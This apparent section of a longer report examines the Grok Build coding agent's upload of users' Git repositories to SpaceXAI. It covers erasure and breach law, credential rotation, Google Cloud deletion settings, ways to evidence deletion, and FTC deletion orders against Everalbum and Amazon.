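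In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A company normally has one month to respond and can take two more in complex cases. It must also tell anyone it shared the data with about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Those recipients could include an analytics firm that Musk's promise did not cover. The right has exceptions, including one for data that a company needs for legal claims.

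Git normally records a name and email address with every commit, so almost any repository that includes its history contains personal data about everyone who worked on it, even though source code is not personal data merely because a person wrote it. A programmer who had never used Grok Build could therefore have a right to ask SpaceXAI to erase their data because a colleague had used it, but they might not know that the data had been uploaded.

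In its October 2026 privacy policy, archived by ConductAtlas, the company acknowledges that people may have a right to request deletion, subject to legal exceptions. California residents have a comparable right under state law, and the company reports each year on how it handled their requests. SpaceXSI's *CCPA Transparency Report* covers 2025, before Grok Build existed, so it does not include requests arising from the uploads.

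The GDPR's breach-reporting rules apply less clearly to this case. A company must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The regulation defines a breach as a failure of security, such as an unauthorised disclosure, so SpaceXAI could argue that its program worked as designed and no outsider got in. A regulator might then ask whether the company had a legal basis for collecting the data, whether it had informed people properly, and why it needed so much. The number of people in the EU who used Grok Build is unknown, and the free offer of Grok 4.5 was not initially available there.

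### Inquiries into other Grok products

No regulator or plaintiff is known to have opened a case specifically about Grok Build's uploads by early December 2026. Several cases about other Grok products could easily give the opposite impression:

- In February, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), announced an investigation into whether X's Irish company and X.AI had complied with data protection law in developing and deploying Grok. Grok Build did not launch until May.
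- The Irish regulator is investigating X over nonconsensual sexualised images posted there, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*.
- Two US state attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over sexualised images, as reported in ABC 10 News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).
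- X suspended the use of data gathered by Grok Bot, a different AI agent, for training after the Irish regulator objected, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

The Grok Bot case is the closest to Grok Build, because the regulator was concerned about information on people other than the user. The regulator, the Data Protection Commission, raised the same concern more generally in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December. When someone connects an agent to a private messaging account, the people who write to them probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. Several companies, which the regulator did not name, have promised not to train on such messages. The statement does not mention source code, but colleagues and customers whose details were in an uploaded repository were in much the same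 position.

### One password, from commit to deletion

Suppose that SpaceXAI keeps Musk's promise perfectly. A single database password shows how much risk could remain:

1. In March, a developer commits a settings file containing the password.
2. In April, the developer removes the password from the file and commits again. The March version stays in the Git history, and the database still accepts the password.
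3. On 9 July, the developer tries Grok Build. It sends SpaceXAI a Git bundle that includes the March version.
4. Later that summer, SpaceXAI deletes the bundle and every backup of it.

The database still accepts the password, so anyone who copied it from the bundle between 9 July and the deletion can log in, whatever SpaceXAI does to its own files. There is no evidence that anyone copied passwords this way, but the developer cannot rule it out, and replacing a password is usually a small inconvenience compared with the damage an intruder could do. CyberInsider therefore advised everyone who had used Grok Build in the affected period to replace any credentials that might have been in the uploaded code.

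Changing the settings file again would not help, because the old password will work until it is disabled in the database. The developer should create a new password, switch the programs that need it over, and then disable the old one. This order avoids an interruption, but anyone who sees signs of an intruder should disable the old password at once. The database's login records since 9 July may show connections from unfamiliar addresses. The new password has to stay out of the repository, or the next tool that copies the repository's history will collect it too.

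Developers deciding which credentials to replace need to check old commits and any ignored files the agent may have opened, as well as their current files. Those who ran Grok Build from their home directory should include their SSH keys.

Some secrets are harder to replace. If a repository contained an encryption key, switching to a new key protects data encrypted from then on, but anyone with both the old key and an old copy of the encrypted data can still read it. A password manager's database is normally encrypted under a master password, and someone with a copy can keep guessing that password on their own computer for as long as they like. Changing the master password does not affect the copy, so if the old master password was weak, the safest course is to replace the passwords stored inside, starting with email and banking.

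Companies cannot replace the code itself or customer records. If someone read a company's pricing algorithm while it was in the bucket, they would still know it after the file was deleted.

### Code and data that belong to clients

A freelancer who opened a client's project in Grok Build may have sent the client's trade secrets to SpaceXAI. The client has no Grok account, so it cannot run /privacy or check the settings. SpaceXAI may not know whose code it received, because the account was in the freelancer's name. The client will probably learn of the upload only if the freelancer mentions it.

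Whether the freelancer has to do so depends first on the contract. Confidentiality agreements often prohibit sharing code with third parties without permission, and some require prompt notice of any unauthorised disclosure. An employee would normally report the matter to the employer's security or legal team, which can check what the firm has promised its customers.

Uploads that include personal data can create further legal duties. Repositories sometimes contain real customer records, perhaps because someone copied part of a live database for testing. Under the GDPR, a business that handles such records for a client must tell the client without undue delay after learning of a breach. The client may then have 72 hours to inform its regulator. SpaceXAI's argument that its program worked as designed would not help either party much, because from the client's perspective an outside company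 received personal data without authorisation. A lawyer would need to judge whether a particular upload is a reportable breach, and the time limits are a reason to ask early.

A useful notice would name the repository and the dates the developer used Grok Build, describe any secrets or personal data in the files and history, and list the passwords already replaced. Before uninstalling the program, the developer should save its local logs, which may be the only record of which folders it queued for upload. The developer can mention Musk's promise to delete the data but should not tell the client that SpaceXAI has deleted it, because the developer cannot know that.

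## What would count as proof of deletion

Developers cannot confirm to their clients that SpaceXAI has deleted the code, because the evidence is on computers they cannot inspect. Proving that no copy exists is also harder than proving that one does, because it requires checking everywhere a copy could be, including backups, engineers' laptops and other companies' servers.

On 14 July, cereblab described the deletion as "not yet confirmed complete". CBINEWS reported the next day that there was still no independent way to check it.

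A checker can prove that data is gone from a device if the device has a known amount of memory and no access to other storage. If the memory is exactly one gigabyte, the checker can send the device a gigabyte of random data and ask for all of it back. A device that returns every byte had no room to keep anything else. This doesn't work on a cloud company, which can always add another disk. For Grok Build, evidence can at most show that surviving copies are unlikely.

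### What happens to a deleted file in Google's cloud

SpaceXAI kept the repositories in Google Cloud Storage, where a delete command often does not erase a file immediately. The result depends on the storage bucket's settings, which SpaceXAI has not published.

By default, Google Cloud keeps a deleted object recoverable for seven days. During this time, the customer cannot read the object but can restore it, according to Google Cloud's *Soft delete* documentation. Customers can choose a period from 7 to 90 days or turn the feature off. A change applies only to later deletions, so a company that deletes its files and then turns soft delete off must still wait out the original period.

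Object versioning can preserve a file for much longer. When it is on, an ordinary delete command turns the file into a "noncurrent" version. Google Cloud's *Object Versioning* explains that this version remains readable until a person or an automatic rule removes it. Ordinary listings leave it out, so an engineer could see no files in the bucket and honestly report that it was empty. Turning versioning off does not remove the old versions.

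A retention policy blocks deletion of an object until it reaches an age set by the customer, up to 100 years. The customer can normally shorten or remove the policy, but Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* describes an option to lock it permanently. Companies use locks mainly to meet record-keeping rules, for example in finance, so a lock on a bucket of coding sessions would be surprising.

Suppose Grok Build uploaded an object on 9 July 2026 and an employee gave an ordinary delete command on 13 July, the day of Musk's promise. The outcome would depend on which settings SpaceXAI had chosen:

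| Assumed bucket settings | Effect of the command on 13 July | When SpaceXAI could no longer recover the object |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete and versioning both off | Permanent deletion | 13 July 2026 |
| Google's defaults: seven days of soft delete, no versioning | Recovery state | 20 July 2026 |
| 90 days of soft delete, no versioning | Recovery state | 11 October 2026 |
| Versioning on, with no rule for removing old versions | The object becomes a readable noncurrent version | Never, unless someone removes that version |
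| Locked retention policy of one year, no versioning | The command fails | Not before July 2027 |

SpaceXAI may well have kept the default settings, but it had a financial reason to turn soft delete off, since customers pay for storage during the recovery period. Google Cloud also recommends turning it off for temporary files that a company writes and deletes often.

Google may not have erased an object yet even when SpaceXAI can no longer restore it. Google Cloud keeps several copies on its active systems and regularly backs those systems up. Deletion from the active systems generally takes about two months, and Google commits to deleting everything, including backups, within about 180 days. Counting from 13 July, the active copies would be gone by about mid-September and the last backup by 9 January 2027. If Google starts counting only when SpaceXAI can no longer restore the object, the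 last date would be 16 January under the default settings.

Google's time limit for deleting backups had not passed by early December 2026, so the timetable alone could not yet show that the backups were gone. The backups pose little practical risk, because Google encrypts stored data and can make a backup unreadable by destroying the key before it overwrites the backup.

These limits apply only to the deleted object. If an engineer had copied it to another bucket, the copy would have its own settings and no deletion date.

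### Statements, certificates and requests from users

Musk's post is the weakest kind of evidence. He wrote it before anyone could have finished deleting the data, so it cannot show that no copies survive. A later post saying the deletion was complete would add a date, but readers would still have to trust the company.

A signed certificate can make a claim of deletion more precise by naming the data, the systems, the method and the date. An engineer with access could check a claim such as "we have deleted every object in grok-code-session-traces created before 13 July, including noncurrent versions". If the signatory swears to it under penalty of perjury, they have a strong reason to check first. But even an honest signatory may not know about every copy, so the certificate can still be wrong.

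Amazon made a similar promise about Alexa, its voice assistant, telling users that they could delete their voice recordings and location data. In 2023 the Justice Department alleged that Amazon had sometimes failed to honour deletion requests and had not told the users. The FTC said that even when Amazon discovered it had failed to delete location data, it repeatedly failed to fix the problem. A large company's systems may not do what its managers think they do, so it can fail to delete data despite a signature.

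Users can also check the deletion by asking for a copy of their personal data, which European and Californian law allow many people to do. If SpaceXAI sent back a repository from June, the deletion would be incomplete. An empty reply could mean that the company had deleted the repository, or that it had searched only the user's chats and account details. A request that names the repository, the dates and the storage bucket makes a careless search less likely and a false answer harder to excuse.

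Such a request would have been more useful before the deletion, when it might have shown users exactly what the company held.

Grok Build's duplicate check might offer another test, because the storage addresses that cereblab recovered contained SHA-256 hashes of files. In principle, someone who still had a unique file could calculate its hash and query the server for it. A match would suggest that the company still had the file, or at least a record of it, but a failure to match would cover only the storage that the server had checked, which might not include Git bundles. Nobody has published such a test, the server may no longer respond to these queries, and sending them without permission could break the company's terms.

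### What the bucket's logs could show

Google can log who reads, copies or deletes the objects in a bucket. SpaceXAI could publish a summary of these logs without revealing anyone's code. The summary would be better evidence than a deletion certificate because Google's systems create the log entries as events happen.

How useful the logs are depends on the settings SpaceXAI chose before July. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, Google always records the deletion of a whole bucket, but it records reads and deletions of individual objects only if the customer has turned on "Data Access" logs, which are off by default. If SpaceXAI had not turned them on by June, it cannot use them now to find out who opened a repository that month.

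Engineers often empty a bucket with millions of files by setting a lifecycle rule, an instruction to delete everything over a certain age. Google's audit logs don't track changes made by these rules, so SpaceXAI could have deleted every file without having an audit entry for any of them.

Deleting the bucket itself would leave a clearer record, because Google would log the deletion and any restoration during the recovery period. A deletion entry with no restoration entry by the end of that period would be strong evidence that SpaceXAI could no longer retrieve anything from the bucket.

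Logs are less useful for finding copies. They can identify the destination when someone copies an object to another Google bucket, but if someone downloads it to a laptop, the logs record only which account read it. SpaceXAI would then have to ask that person what happened to the file.

### What an outside audit could add

An outside auditor with access to the company's Google account could look beyond the bucket and compare the settings, logs and invoices. The invoices are useful because Google issues them. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that customers keep paying for a soft-deleted object until its recovery period ends. The storage bill should therefore fall at that point, and if it did not, the auditor would need to find out what was still stored.

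The auditor could then search other buckets, fault reports, test cases and training data for copies, and interview the engineers who had access. This would be far stronger evidence than one bucket's logs.

A search that finds nothing is convincing only if it would have found the file had it been there. Before the deletion, an auditor could have checked that a search found one of cereblab's canaries in the bucket. If the same search found nothing afterwards, that would have been evidence of deletion. It is probably too late for that now, but an auditor could still place a new test file in each system and see whether the search finds it. The test file should be inside a Git bundle, because Git compresses file contents and a plain text search would miss them.

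An audit covers only the systems the auditor knows about, and only as they are at the time of the visit. It could miss a copy on a personal computer if the owner didn't disclose it. Users would also need to know what the auditor examined, since a company can hire a reputable firm to check one storage bucket and then announce that it passed an audit.

### Destroying the encryption keys

Destroying an encryption key can remove access even to copies that nobody has found. If SpaceXAI had encrypted a repository before storing it, every backup of the stored file would be encrypted too, and nobody could read them once all copies of the key were gone. Google Cloud calls this technique cryptographic erasure and uses it alongside ordinary deletion in Cloud Storage.

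This is the strongest evidence SpaceXAI could offer for the copies it covers, but it doesn't cover code that someone decrypted earlier and saved elsewhere. Someone could also have copied the key, so the original difficulty remains, but guarding one short key in special hardware is much easier than tracking terabytes of files.

The technique also requires preparation. If SpaceXAI had used one key for old and new uploads, destroying it would also have erased data from users who had since agreed to let the company keep it. If SpaceXAI had relied on Google's default encryption, Google would have managed the keys, and SpaceXAI would need Google to confirm that they were destroyed. SpaceXAI has not said which arrangement it used.

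### Why planted passwords test only one way

A developer could have put a fake password in a repository and set up an alarm that goes off when anyone tries to use it. If the alarm went off in December, someone would evidently have the password.

The alarm would not show that SpaceXAI had failed to delete its copy. A thief might have taken the password from the bucket in July, before the deletion, or from the developer's laptop. The password might also have leaked through a different Grok Build feature. In November 2026 the security firm Claroc tested 43,551 addresses of apps that people had built and published with Grok. Of the 37,571 still online, about 95% opened without a login, and some contained employees' passwords in plain text. SpaceXAI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them. A developer who had published an app containing the fake password could not tell which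 leak had set off the alarm.

If nobody tries the planted password, that is even less informative. A copy can remain unread in a forgotten backup for years, and an engineer who does read it has no reason to try the password. The password also had to be in the repository before the upload, because one planted today can only reveal problems with data that leaves the machine later.

Canaries can also help check whether the company trained on uploaded code. If a Grok model could complete a secret marker that had appeared only in an uploaded repository, that would be strong evidence that the company had trained on that repository. cereblab's markers are no longer suitable because a model could have learned them from the published analysis. A model's failure to complete a marker would prove little, since models do not memorise most of what they are trained on.

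### Research on verifiable deletion

Computer scientists have designed systems that give users evidence of deletion, but these systems rely on other assumptions instead of the company's word. *IoT Expunge* (2020), which deals with data from networked sensors, divides the problem into two tasks, finding every copy of the data and everything derived from it, and erasing the data from the storage medium so that nobody can recover it.

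The proposed method handles erasure and assumes that the data exists on a single storage device. The paper describes tracking copies as "a significant independent problem in itself", and for Grok Build this is harder than the erasure.

The paper also argues that encrypting data, as cloud providers commonly do, is not enough to make it unrecoverable. Google Cloud, however, describes cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the encryption key, as an industry standard. Both positions are reasonable. With modern encryption, a file is unreadable if the key is gone, but an outsider has no simple way to confirm that it is.

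Li and Ni (2023), in *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage*, try to solve the problem of the key. Their system, SevDel, combines three techniques:

- A zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates a fact without revealing the information behind it, lets a customer verify that the provider has encrypted the stored data. The customer does not have to download the data to check.
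- The system relies on Intel SGX to guarantee that the encryption keys are deleted. SGX is a protected area inside some Intel processors that is meant to keep secrets even from the computer's owner.
- A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, penalises a provider that discloses the data.

A customer of such a system would have to trust Intel's hardware, rather than the provider's managers, with the key. But researchers have extracted secrets from SGX several times, including with the Foreshadow attack in 2018. The penalty also implies that the provider could still leak the data, since it would otherwise be unnecessary.

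A coding agent's model normally has to process code in readable form, and the company running it could make another copy at that moment. Storage systems like this are not designed to prevent that. Grok Build did not need to send the repository bundles to the model, so SpaceXAI could have let users encrypt them with keys kept on their own machines. A user could then have destroyed the key without asking anyone. But the company could not have used the bundles for debugging unless the user shared the key.

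None of this can work retroactively, because SpaceXAI received the repositories in readable form. No later proof about a key can rule out that someone kept an earlier copy.

### What Everalbum had to delete and swear to

Regulators have had to settle for less than mathematical proof. In its case against the photo app maker Everalbum, the FTC relied on deadlines, sworn statements and the power to inspect records. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete:

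- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, the "face embeddings" (numerical descriptions of faces) it had made from the images of users who had not expressly consented;
- within 90 days, any model or algorithm it had developed wholly or partly with biometric information from the app's users.

For each of these, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the material. If a law or court order required it to keep something, it had to describe what it was keeping and why. It then had to swear to the deletion within 30 days after that obligation ended. SpaceXAI could use the same approach if a lawsuit prevented it from deleting some repositories, and users would know about the exception.

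According to the JOLT Digest, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement to delete models an "important course correction" because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep algorithms built with improperly obtained data.

The FTC could also demand records and further sworn reports within ten days and interview willing employees. But the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's systems. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reported that the company, by then called Paravision, said it had already deleted the training data and algorithms.

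The FTC agreed to publish Paravision's compliance report, with trade secrets removed, after the World Privacy Forum asked for it, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021). In the redacted report, Paravision wrote that the images it collected for product development came only from public datasets, consenting employees and outside suppliers bound by contract. Readers could see what the company claimed to be using instead of customers' photos, but they couldn't check whether the claim was true.

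### What Amazon had to prove about Alexa

The Alexa case led to a weaker rule on models and a longer period of supervision. The FTC's *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2023) alleged that until September 2019 Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent deleted them. Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty.

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023) required Amazon to delete voice and location data that users had asked it to delete, and children's data when a parent had asked. Amazon also had to find children's profiles unused for at least 18 months and delete the personal information in them within 90 days, unless a parent objected or the child started using the profile again.

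Once Amazon had processed a deletion, it could not use the data to create or improve a model or other "data product". But the order expressly allowed Amazon to keep using products it had created before the deletion. If the same rule applied to Grok Build, SpaceXAI could delete a repository and keep any model it had already trained on that code. Under the Everalbum rule, it would have to delete the model as well. That would be a drastic remedy for a general-purpose language model, because one company's code might be a tiny part of the training data.

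The FTC's proposed *Stipulated Order* (2023) required a vice president with responsibility for Alexa to certify every year for ten years that Amazon was following the order and had corrected or disclosed any serious failure it knew of. The certification had to rest on the personal knowledge of the vice president or of experts the vice president reasonably relied on. Amazon also had to keep records of users' deletion requests, its responses, and which managers were responsible for deletion.

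These records would have allowed requests to be compared with results, which is useful because the alleged failures were in carrying out deletions. Grok Build needs a similar record for a single very large deletion, but no known order requires SpaceXAI to keep one.

### The least SpaceXAI could disclose

A Grok Build user does not need certainty to act reasonably, and most people accept weaker evidence from companies they trust. SpaceXAI has to offer more than a general assurance because it collected whole repositories without clearly telling users and then described the deletion in ambiguous terms. At a minimum, it should publish:

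1. A list of the kinds of data it deleted and every system it cleared, including session records, other buckets, engineers' copies and material derived from the code.
2. The date it finished, together with the bucket's settings for soft delete, versioning and retention, and the date by which the last backup will expire.
3. A summary of the logs showing the deletion and any reading or copying of repositories beforehand. If it had not turned on the relevant logs, it should admit that it cannot tell.
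4. Any data it has kept, with the reason and the date when it expects to delete it.
5. A plain answer on whether it used the repositories to train or test models, and what happened to those models if it did.
6. A sworn statement from a named executive, and a report from an outside auditor who checked the first five points and describes what they examined.

SpaceXAI should also tell each user which repositories it received and when, so that they know whether the deletion concerned their own code.

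The company could disclose all of this without revealing anyone's code. It would not have to destroy encryption keys or adopt a system like SevDel, though proof that it had destroyed the keys would strengthen the case. No disclosure can rule out that a dishonest engineer kept a private copy. But a sincere deletion is more likely to fail because of a forgotten backup or an old version left in the bucket, and an auditor who had seen the settings, logs and invoices would have a good chance of finding either.

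SpaceXAI could publish most of this immediately. If it gave the delete command on 13 July, Google's 180-day limit for deleting backups would end in January 2027, and SpaceXAI could not rely on that limit to show that the backups were gone before then. Google could confirm sooner that it had destroyed the keys.
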